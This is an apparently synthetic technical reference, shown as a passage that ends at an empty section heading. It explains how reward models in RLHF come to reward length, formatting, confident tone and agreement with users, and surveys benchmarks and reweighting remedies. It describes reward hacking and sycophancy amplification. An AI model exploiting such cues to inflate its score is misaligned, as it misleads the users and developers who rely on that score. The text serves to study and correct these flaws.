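# Training reward models to ignore spurious cues with reweighted data and counterfactual preference pairs

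## How reward models come to reward length, formatting and agreement

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how good the answer is. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which a language model that already writes fluently, called the policy, learns to write answers people prefer. Human judges are too slow and expensive to rate every answer the policy writes during this training, so the reward model rates them instead.

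Many reward models give higher scores to answers that are longer, contain bold text or lists, sound confident or agree with the user, even when these features add nothing. Such a feature is called a spurious cue because it predicts which answer people chose in the training data but does not itself make the answer better. The remedies in this reference all change how developers train the reward model, so this section starts with the ordinary training procedure.

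### Learning a score from comparisons

Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, so reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that it is wise to check a recent source. GPT-4's answer was labelled chosen. It gave the right name, but it was also longer, at 33 words against two, and more careful in tone, and the label doesn't record why it was preferred.

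To turn such labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the label people actually gave:

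loss = −ln σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ).

The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over all pairs. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

### Why a cue earns a score

In their survey, Liu and colleagues point out that if the score is a weighted sum of features of the answer, minimising this loss is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. If one of those features is length and every weight starts at zero, the slope of the loss with respect to the length weight is minus one half of the average difference in length (chosen minus rejected). A small positive weight on length therefore lowers the loss whenever chosen answers are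 longer on average, even if length had nothing to do with why they were chosen.

A reward model ends training with a weight on length only if length improves its predictions beyond what its other features provide. If the model measured quality perfectly and the labels reflected only quality, length would not improve the predictions. Real reward models measure quality far from perfectly. Length is much easier to measure than, for example, whether a proof is correct, so it becomes a proxy for the part of quality that the model fails to measure.

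Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if the winning answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs, a model that only counts tokens (the word fragments language models read) is right 80% of the time. They also prove that when a cue and real quality rise and fall together perfectly, no amount of such data can show whether the labels depended on the cue, because a model that rewards the cue and one that ignores it fit equally well.

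Real datasets are less lopsided than 80:20. The longer answer wins 56–63% of the time in open preference datasets, according to a count by Singhal and colleagues cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). Some of that imbalance is probably justified, since a longer answer can contain more of what the user asked for. Wang and colleagues blame both the data, where surface cues do predict the chosen answer, and the learning process, which finds a solution that exploits the cues and may exaggerate them. Reward models learn to reward agreement in the same way, since raters who favour answers that affirm their beliefs can pass that preference on to the score.

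### How few pairs are enough

The most direct experiment on these cues tests formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took answers that contained a pattern, such as bold text or a list, removed the pattern, and scored both versions, using 200 pairs per pattern. A reward model indifferent to the pattern should score the formatted version higher about half the time. FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, an open reward model trained on a large mixture of public preference data, scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of pairs and the list version higher in 68.5%. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, favored the bold and list versions at rates of 89.5% and 75.75%, with ties counted as half.

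They then deliberately trained reward models to have the preference. They started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset with ratings by GPT-4, kept the pairs with a clear difference in rating, and deleted every sample that contained the pattern under study. They then added a small number of biased pairs to this baseline. In each biased pair, the chosen answer had the pattern and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained a reward model on each mixture, starting from Llama-3-8B-it, an open model from Meta.

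| Biased pairs added | List version scores higher | Bold version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | not reported |

With 200 test pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points for rates near 50%, so the small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The jump from 51.0% to 71.5% with 0.14% biased pairs is well beyond sampling error. The baseline model still favoured bold text, even though deleting the formatted samples had left none in its preference data.

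The experiment makes the formatting cue easy to learn. The two answers in a biased pair differ only in formatting, so only formatting can explain the label, and the deletions left no pairs in the baseline that would teach the opposite preference. The result shows how readily a reward model learns a cue when no examples contradict it. Ordinary datasets also contain lists in rejected answers, so the result doesn't show how much biased data it would take to produce the same preference there. The percentages also measure how often the formatted version wins but not by how much, and that margin matters a good deal once a policy is optimized against the score.

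### Three uses of the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This requires no further training.

In reinforcement learning the policy itself changes. Training raises the policy's average score while charging it for drifting from the model it started as:

maximise: average r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, starting policy).

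KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the strength of this penalty. The objective has an exact solution, which practical algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) approximate:

new probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × exp( r(x, y) / β ).

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. The factor grows faster when the penalty weight β is small. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that with no penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer.

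The third use goes through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived by solving the formula above for the reward. The reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between new and starting probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one compares two answers. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss on the policy directly:

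DPO loss = −ln σ( β ln(new/starting probability of chosen) − β ln(new/starting probability of rejected) ).

DPO needs no separate reward model when it trains on human labels. But developers often want labels on the policy's own fresh answers, and they use a reward model to produce them. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, sampled five answers per prompt and used the highest-scoring as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. Through these labels, the policy also learns any cue the reward model has picked up.

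All three uses can lead to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving what the score was supposed to measure, or while making it worse. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that a reward model can be accurate on average over the answers in its training data and still fail during optimisation. Optimisation favours answers whose scores are too high, and it moves the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare or absent in the labelled data.

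### From a mild preference to a near certainty

A hypothetical example, not taken from the works cited, shows the size of the effect. Suppose a dataset consists of pairs of equally good answers, one long and one short, and people chose the long one 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the model's predicted probability matches that frequency, which requires a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 in favour of the long answer. If a policy that initially writes long and short answers equally often is then trained on this reward with a KL penalty of weight β, the optimum multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(0.405/β). At β = 0.1 the factor is about 58, so about 98% of the policy's answers are long. At β = 0.05 the factor exceeds 3,000. The policy would reproduce people's 60:40 split only at β = 1.

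Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reach the same result by a different derivation in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They prove that when a share p of raters prefers one of two answers, the optimal policy gives that answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times p^(1/β). For a 60:40 split and β = 0.1, the ratio is 0.6^10 / 0.4^10, again about 58. In their example, an 80% majority becomes a probability of 99.9999%. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so the 60:40 example shows the weakest amplification in that range.

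The other two uses of the score also amplify the preference for length. If length is all that separates the scores, best-of-N returns a short answer only when all N samples are short. If half of all samples are short, that happens one time in sixteen at N = 4. Even a score gap of 0.01 is enough to produce this result. Labelling for DPO also ignores the size of the gap. The reward model marks the long answer as chosen every time, so people's 60:40 preference for long answers becomes 100:0 in the new dataset.

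Real answers differ in many ways at once, which weakens these effects. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the general condition for any trait, with agreement with a user's false belief as its main case. At the KL-regularised optimum, a trait becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with exp(r/β) across the starting policy's answers. The condition for best-of-N is the same, except that a power of the answer's rank by score replaces the exponential. So the trait has to be over-represented among high-scoring answers, and optimisation cannot amplify a trait that the starting policy never shows.

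The measured effects are milder than in the toy example but still large. Zhang and colleagues ran best-of-N with a reward model that carried both injected preferences. As N grew, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Training moved the policy further. The starting model used bold text in 0.37% of its answers and lists in 27%. One round of DPO on labels from the reward model raised these shares to 4.2% and 44.8%, and PPO raised them to 22.7% and 46.9%. Iterative DPO, which gathers and labels fresh answers in each of three rounds, raised them to 26.9% and 55.6%.

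Natural preference data can produce as much bold text without injected pairs. An earlier policy by another team, trained by iterative DPO from the same starting model but against a reward model with no injected pairs, used bold text in 41.5% of its answers. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares answers with a baseline's, that policy raised the length-controlled win rate, the share of comparisons won after a statistical adjustment for length, from 10.2% to 33.1%. Some of that gain may well come from formatting, because the adjustment doesn't correct for it and GPT-4's judgments favor bold text and lists. Scores changed only slightly on tests with checkable answers: from 30.0 to 30.7 on the MATH benchmark, from 76.9 to 80.5 on the easier GSM8K, and from 63.4 down to 62.8 on HumanEval, a coding test.

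### Three places to intervene

A developer can leave the faulty score alone and optimise it less hard, by raising β or lowering N, at the price of giving up real improvements along with the spurious ones. The alternative is to repair the score. Training a reward model means minimising a quantity of the form

average over pairs of ( weight × −ln σ(score gap) ) + penalty,

where ordinary training sets every weight to 1 and the penalty to zero. The expression offers three places to act.

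Changing the weights lets some comparisons count for more than others, for example those in which the shorter answer won.

One way to change the set of pairs is to delete some, but this can lower accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold text or lists, they lost 57% of their data, and accuracy on the hard conversational part of RewardBench, a test set for reward models, fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Adding pairs is more promising. A developer can write the same answer with and without its list and label the pair a tie, which sets the target probability at 0.5. The pairs that instilled the bias were built the same way but had a different label, which gives some reason to expect that a modest number of tied pairs could also weaken it.

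Changing the loss means replacing that zero penalty with a nonzero one, such as a penalty that grows with the correlation between score and length across a batch of answers.

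## Deciding what is spurious and measuring how much a reward model relies on it

All three interventions require developers to decide which features of an answer deserve reward. A developer who labels a pair as a tie claims that its two answers are equally good. If the version with a list was easier to follow, the reward model learns something false from that label.

### When a longer answer deserves a higher score

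*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) formally divides an answer's features into causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, which determine how good the answer is, and spurious attributes, such as length and formatting. The true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes, so once those are known, the spurious attributes give no further information about it.

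This gives a definition of what to measure. Take two versions of an answer that match in everything that matters to quality, one with the cue and one without:

reliance on the cue = average of [ r(x, version with the cue) − r(x, version without it) ], with quality held fixed.

The target is zero. The condition on quality is needed because the same feature can be useful in one answer and padding in another. A numbered list helps someone who asks how to reset a router, since they will carry out the steps one at a time, but it adds nothing to an answer about the capital of Peru. Someone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with their blood-pressure tablets needs the longer answer, which names the drugs ibuprofen interferes with.

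Language models that act as judges also tend to favour long answers. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) explain this through an answer's desirability and its information mass, roughly the amount it tells the reader. They use one prompt to request a verbose response full of trivia, unrelated details and anecdotes, and another to request a direct response enriched with whatever strengthens the central argument. Both prompts are likely to produce long answers, but only the second adds material that benefits the reader. A remedy that treats all length alike would discard this useful material along with the padding.

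A simpler target, zero correlation between score and length across a whole dataset, creates a new bias. Suppose a reward model measures quality perfectly, and quality rises by an average of 0.5 points for every extra 100 words. Its scores should then correlate with length. Removing the correlation means subtracting 0.5 points per 100 words, so if two answers are equally good but one is 300 words longer, the longer one would score 1.5 points lower.

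A useful measurement has to vary the cue without changing the quality of the response. Nobody can do this perfectly with text, and most attempts use a language model to rewrite responses, which introduces its own errors.

### Nine pairings from three styles

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* to test whether reward models put correctness above style. It has 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, maths and coding, each with a right and a wrong answer. Nearly all the answers come from GPT-4o, so recognising a stronger model's writing does little to help a reward model pick the right one. For chat, they got GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its own good answers, and human annotators checked both versions. For maths and code, they sampled many answers to each prompt and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For safety, the wrong answer is either harmful or a needless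 refusal.

GPT-4o's ordinary output is detailed and formatted in Markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and lists. GPT-4o then stripped the Markdown to make a plain detailed version, and summarised the plain version to make a concise one. Three styles of right answer against three styles of wrong answer give nine pairings:

| Right answer | against concise wrong answer | against plain detailed wrong answer | against Markdown wrong answer |
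|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Plain detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the Easy pairings the right answer has the richer style, and in the Hard pairings the wrong answer does. A reward model that ignored style should have similar accuracy on all three splits. The model with the best average in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 28.4% on Hard maths. Ordinary training still produces this pattern. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on a public preference dataset, and it scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard.

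Another reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, gave almost no extra reward for correctness in one example. It gave 4.48 to the correct answer that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong, lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

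Hard accuracy can be misleading on its own. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% on Easy, 67.6% on Normal and 69.4% on Hard. Its Hard score was the best among the 20 leading models, but it did better when the right answer was the plainer one, which means it was biased toward plainer answers. A program that always picked the shorter answer could get nearly every Hard pairing right without evaluating the content. Anyone who reports a gain on Hard should therefore also report Easy accuracy.

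The rewriting also changed the answers' content. In chat, the concise right answers average 40 tokens and the plain detailed ones 351, so the concise ones must leave information out. A Hard pairing may therefore set a short, true answer against a long one that contains a planted error and much accurate material. Most people would probably still choose the short answer, but a reward model that picks the long one isn't necessarily responding to length. Stripping the Markdown also seems to have removed content. On safety prompts it cut the average right answer from 385 tokens to 172, and formatting symbols are unlikely to make up more than half of a text.

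### Rewriting twice

Rewriting a response to change one attribute can also change others, but these side effects sometimes cancel out. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses this cancellation to estimate how much an attribute such as length or sentiment changes a reward model's score.

The naive estimate of how much a reward model relies on an attribute is the average score of answers with the attribute minus the average score of answers without it. This mixes the attribute's effect with the effects of everything that accompanies it. If the gloomy reviews in a dataset are also full of typos, a reward model that penalizes typos will appear to penalize gloom.

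A better method is to have a language model rewrite each answer so that only the attribute changes, then compare the reward model's scores for the original and the rewrite. But language models often make other changes too. GPT-4o corrects typos even when told to change nothing else, so the difference in scores includes the effect of those corrections.

RATE rewrites the answer a second time, back to its original state on the attribute, and compares the two rewrites:

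- if the original has the attribute: effect = r(attribute removed, then restored) − r(attribute removed)
- if the original lacks it: effect = r(attribute added) − r(attribute added, then removed)

The estimate is the average over all answers. The rewriter has processed both texts in each comparison, so both have had their typos fixed.

To test RATE on a case where they knew the true effect, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. An opening vowel should have almost no effect on a review's score. One such review, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. The rewrite that made it begin with a consonant also fixed the typos, and scored −5.6. The second rewrite, which restored the opening vowel, also scored −5.6. The single-rewrite comparison gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if an opening vowel lowered the score by two points. RATE, which compares the two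 rewrites, gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the typos increased, while RATE's stayed near zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects have to follow the same distribution whichever way it changes the attribute, and they have to affect the score additively, without interacting with anything else. Typo-fixing fits the first assumption well, but length is harder because a rewriter told to lengthen an answer will tend to add content, and one told to shorten it will tend to drop content. This change in content reverses with the change in length, so it doesn't cancel, and RATE measures length together with whatever this rewriter adds. Reber and colleagues accept that the wording of the instruction determines which attribute is measured, and that judging the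 quality of the rewrites remains subjective.

With that caveat, they found that on widely used reward models the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that much of the reported length bias may be an artefact of naive evaluation. If the rewriter adds useful content when it lengthens an answer, that should raise RATE's estimate, so it is unlikely to explain why the estimates are small.

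The difference also affects how one judges a remedy. NCSOFT built Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B to correct several biases, including length, in FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, the model with the strong preference for bold text. RATE showed less improvement on length than the naive comparison did, and a possible new penalty on complex answers. The overall gain looks real but moderate. On RM-Bench, the corrected model scored 50.2% on Hard, against 43.3% for FsfairX, but lost about two points on Easy.

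### Changing the wording of both answers

A reward model can also depend on details that nobody thought to list as cues. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) look for such details in *reWordBench* by altering RewardBench's test pairs in 28 ways that should not change the right choice. Some alterations use fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate everyday noise through paraphrases, typos or translation into Spanish and back. The rest are specific to particular domains, such as renaming the variables in a program.

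They compare rankings rather than raw scores because a reward model could fairly mark down an answer wrapped in twenty quotation marks for style, even though its meaning hasn't changed. If both answers in a pair get the quotation marks, their order should stay the same.

The clearest example of a spurious cue is in RewardBench's maths set, where every correct answer puts its result in a LaTeX box and every wrong answer puts its result under the heading "# Answer". A reward model could score perfectly just by looking for the box. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's ranking accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. A model that relied only on the box would have fallen to nearly zero, so this one was also using the mathematics, but its original score overstated how well it did so.

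In tests of ten leading reward models, the alterations pushed accuracy below chance in many cases. The classifier that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations. Most of these tests change both answers in the same way, so they measure general fragility and can't show whether a model favours length or lists.

Errors in the rewritten text can make a good reward model look bad. Wu and colleagues used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to write the paraphrases. They don't strictly guarantee that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, although they found the results reasonable in small manual checks. If a paraphrase introduces a mistake into the better answer, a reward model that correctly changes its ranking is counted as unstable. Deleting a random word can also reverse a sentence's meaning if the word is "not". For that alteration and the translations, they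 required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the old and new texts, but a sentence with one changed number could probably still pass. The template alterations, including the swapped maths formats, avoid this problem.

### Correct answers that lose on style

Quality is easier to hold fixed in mathematics, because a solution can become much longer and still reach the same result. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used this in *One Bias After Another* to test five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The other two are a model from the Allen Institute for AI and a 2023 model based on DeBERTa.

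Their length test uses the GSM8K maths problems. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct try each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be two or three times longer with the same answer. These longer versions averaged 477 words. Each problem therefore had a triplet of solutions, one concise and correct, one verbose and correct, and one incorrect.

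Fein and colleagues want verbosity alone never to make a reward model choose a wrong answer over a right one, so the correct solution should beat the incorrect one equally often in its concise and verbose forms. They state that they aren't aiming for indifference to length in general.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins, after the repair described below |
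|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias toward longer solutions. It can't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, and its 83.7% accuracy on verbose solutions comes from their length. The four newer models have the opposite bias, and lengthening a correct solution lowers their accuracy by between 7.5 and 25 percentage points. Their developers trained them on data curated to remove the preference for verbosity. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to this curation, which is plausible, but they didn't train the same model with and without it.

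The rewriter could account for part of the drop, because an 8-billion-parameter model that expands a solution to 477 words may add a false step, which a good reward model should penalize. But all five reward models scored the same texts, and AllenAI's model lost more than three times as many points as Skywork-Llama-8B, so the reward models must differ in how they treat verbosity.

A simple correlation would have hidden this. On RewardBench 2, the four newer models' scores rise with answer length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, possibly because good answers in that benchmark tend to be longer. Someone who looked only at these correlations would conclude that the models still favour long answers and might correct them further in the wrong direction.

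The correct way to score hedging is more complicated, because whether doubt is appropriate depends on whether the answer is right. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …" on four sets of questions. They argue that a reward model capable of the task should score a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one.

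The models mostly scored confident answers higher, whether or not they were correct. On GSM8K questions in multiple-choice form, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the direct version in only 0.7% of cases. More seriously, accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. A fixed template adds the hedge, so no rewriting model could have changed the answers' content.

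### Biases that one direction can remove

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove each bias from the finished reward models without retraining them. Their method tells us something about how a reward model represents a cue. Before it outputs a score, a reward model summarises the prompt and answer in a long list of numbers, its hidden state h. For length, they averaged the hidden states of the verbose correct solutions, subtracted the average for the concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that points from concise to verbose. They then removed each hidden state's component along it:

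new h = h − α (p·h) p, usually with α = 1.

If the final layer computes the score as a weighted sum w·h, the score changes by −α (p·h)(w·p). The repair therefore changes the score only if the final layer puts weight on the direction p.

The repair worked fairly well for length, as the last column of the table shows. Three of the four newer models recovered most of the accuracy they had lost on verbose solutions, and the small gain for Skywork-Llama-8B wasn't statistically significant. Accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than a point in all four. DeBERTa fell to about chance on both kinds, as one would expect once its main source of information is gone. Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Using the repaired models to choose the best of 64 answers to new GSM8K questions raised mean accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

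The repair also reduced the average penalty for hedging from 22.6 points to between −3.6 and 1.8, depending on the model. The repaired models still usually scored the direct answer above the hedged one on questions they had ranked correctly, but on questions they had got wrong, the hedged answer scored higher more often in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

A related test suggests that the method can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues appended a low, medium or high confidence rating to correct answers and checked whether the rating a reward model scored highest correlated with its own accuracy on the question. Removing the confidence directions raised that correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. In Skywork-Llama-8B, those directions apparently carried information about how reliable the answer was,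 and a weaker setting of α = 0.5 left the correlation intact.

Position bias, a tendency to favour answers based on their place in a list of options, fell much more in some models than in others. On multiple-choice GSM8K, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, while Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's fell only from 17.2 to 16.0.

Agreement with the user was hard to remove selectively. Fein and colleagues added a line to the prompt in which the user suggests an answer. On questions that the reward models had answered correctly without the suggestion, a wrong suggestion led them to an incorrect answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing an agreement direction often reduced these errors, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right. On BIG-bench questions, the rate at which wrong suggestions misled Skywork-Qwen-8B fell from 36.5%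 to 16.0%, but the share of its own mistakes that a correct suggestion fixed also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. For AllenAI's model on GSM8K, both figures got worse. A correct answer to a user who is right has to agree with that user, so a single agreement direction contains much of what the reward model should keep.

Fein and colleagues place sensitivity to the style of particular language models in the same resistant group. They took 4,800 answers written by 24 models and measured how typical each answer was of each of ten language models, based on how much more probability that model assigned to the text than the others did. The reward models' scores correlated weakly with these measures, with an average absolute correlation of about 0.1, though some pairs of reward model and language model reached 0.2 to 0.4. They argue that this sensitivity can't be removed using a single direction, because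 style is entangled with content. The evidence that it is a bias is weaker than for the other cues, because nobody rewrote these answers to change their style while keeping their quality. The correlation may partly reflect that some models write better answers.

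## Reweighting the comparisons already collected

Reweighting takes less work than the other two interventions because it needs no new answers and usually no new labels. The simplest version is to discard some of the pairs in which the longer answer won, which is equivalent to giving them a weight of zero.

### Balancing by length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, ran an early test of this idea on three datasets and also examined its effect on the policy. WebGPT contains people's judgements of long answers to open questions. Stack takes technical questions from Stack Exchange and treats the answer with more upvotes as chosen. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one from a prompt meant to produce a helpful reply and one from a prompt meant to produce an unhelpful reply. The longer answer was the chosen one in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and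 63.1% of RLCD pairs.

These mild imbalances led to reward models whose scores followed length closely. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. WebGPT had the smallest imbalance and the highest correlation, so the size of the imbalance can't fully explain the correlation.

To balance the data, they grouped pairs by length difference in bins of ten tokens, then discarded pairs until the longer answer won as often as it lost in each bin. They also tried two other changes. One added 25% more pairs, in which an answer to the question beats an answer to an unrelated question. The other kept about half the pairs, chosen by how confident an earlier reward model had been about them.

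| Training data | WebGPT accuracy / correlation | Stack accuracy / correlation | RLCD accuracy / correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.5% / 0.72 | 70% / 0.55 | 80% / 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% / −0.13 | 61.9% / −0.09 | 73.1% / 0.62 |
| Unrelated answers added | 62.5% / 0.35 | 72.6% / 0.37 | 80% / 0.43 |
| Selected by confidence | 58.8% / 0.67 | 59.5% / 0.31 | 77.2% / 0.57 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation and nearly all the accuracy, probably because the ordinary reward model had learned little apart from length. The loss of data probably isn't the main reason, since evening out a 55.7:44.3 split can mean removing as few as 11 pairs in 100. Always picking the longer answer gets 55.7% on this dataset, and a model that stops using length loses that advantage on any test set with the same imbalance. The accuracy figures therefore somewhat understate the quality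 of the balanced models. On Stack, the balanced model still reached 61.9% with almost no correlation, so it had learned something other than length.

On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. Singhal and colleagues suggest that its bias is harder to eliminate, but some of the remaining correlation may reflect quality, since the answers written to be helpful probably contain more information.

They then trained policies with PPO, starting from fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, and compared the answers using a panel of simulated judges built on OpenAI models. Training with the ordinary reward models raised average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The balanced Stack model produced a policy that averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before PPO, and beat the ordinarily trained policy in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, the policy trained with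 the balanced model still averaged 82 tokens and won only 44% of comparisons. They report no balanced policy for WebGPT, where a reward model with close to chance accuracy would have given PPO little useful signal.

The Stack result is the most encouraging, but shorter answers may not explain the higher win rate. Adding unrelated answers gave a 58% win rate on the same dataset, with an average length of 256 tokens. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may also have their own preference for length.

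In other experiments, they examined how much of the ordinary policies' progress came from length. They sorted answers into 20-token length bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. These within-band gains made up only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, against 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. They also replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Policies trained this way won 56% of comparisons against the starting model on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained on the learned rewards.

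Optimising the original reward models more cautiously didn't solve the problem. The methods tested were a stronger KL penalty, a direct penalty on length, rescaled rewards and leaving long outputs out of the updates. Some runs failed to raise the reward, and every run that did raise it still made answers longer than the starting model's.

### What a balancing weight assumes

A developer can use importance weights instead of discarding pairs. A pair's weight is the share of the data its type should make up, divided by the share it actually makes up.

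Take an invented dataset of 100 pairs, in which the longer answer wins 60 and the shorter wins 40. To give each outcome half the total weight, each of the 60 pairs gets 0.5/0.6 = 0.833 and each of the 40 gets 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. Unequal weights waste some information. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted pairs that would give an average of the same precision:

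effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

Here it is 100² / 104.2 = 96, so balancing costs very little. Discarding 20 of the longer-wins pairs would have left only 80.

If the split is 95 to 5, the weights become 0.526 and 10, and the effective sample size falls to about 19. Each of the five rare pairs carries a tenth of the total weight, so a single mislabelled one can seriously distort the reward model.

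The main problem at 60:40 is how the weights shift the fitted effect of length, rather than precision. The weights multiply the odds that the longer answer wins by 0.833/1.25 = 2/3. In a Bradley-Terry model, this adds ln(2/3) = −0.405 to the length effect the model would otherwise have fitted. If all the answers were equally good and people simply preferred longer ones, the unweighted effect would be +0.405 and the weights would bring it to zero.

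Now suppose the longer answers won because they were better, and the reward model has features that measure this quality correctly. The length effect is then zero without reweighting, and the same weights lower it to −0.405. The model now gives the longer of two equally good answers only a 40% chance of winning. Optimising a policy against this score with β = 0.1 would divide its odds of writing the longer answer by about 58, the same factor by which the uncorrected bias multiplied them in the earlier example.

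Real datasets presumably lie somewhere in between. The right weights would remove only the part of the length effect that quality doesn't explain, but a developer can't infer the size of that part from how often longer answers win.

A partial correction is one way to limit the risk. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, use one when they train small reward models to decide which preference pairs a policy should learn from. They split the pairs by whether the chosen answer is at least as long as the rejected one. If the two shares are f₁ and f₂, they sample the first group with share

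exp(f₁/τ) / ( exp(f₁/τ) + exp(f₂/τ) ),

where τ is a temperature they set in advance. At τ = 1, a 60:40 split becomes 55:45, and larger values bring it closer to even. Below about τ = 0.5 the formula makes the imbalance worse. At τ = 0.1, for instance, 60:40 becomes 88:12.

Zhang and colleagues also subtract a multiple of the length difference from the score gap, both in the loss and when they use the finished model. A reward model that could represent length perfectly would learn to cancel this term, so the term can help only because training in practice doesn't reach the exact optimum. Policies trained on the selected pairs did worse without the balancing and the subtraction, but the researchers removed both at once, so the comparison can't show how much the balancing contributed.

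### Weights that change during training

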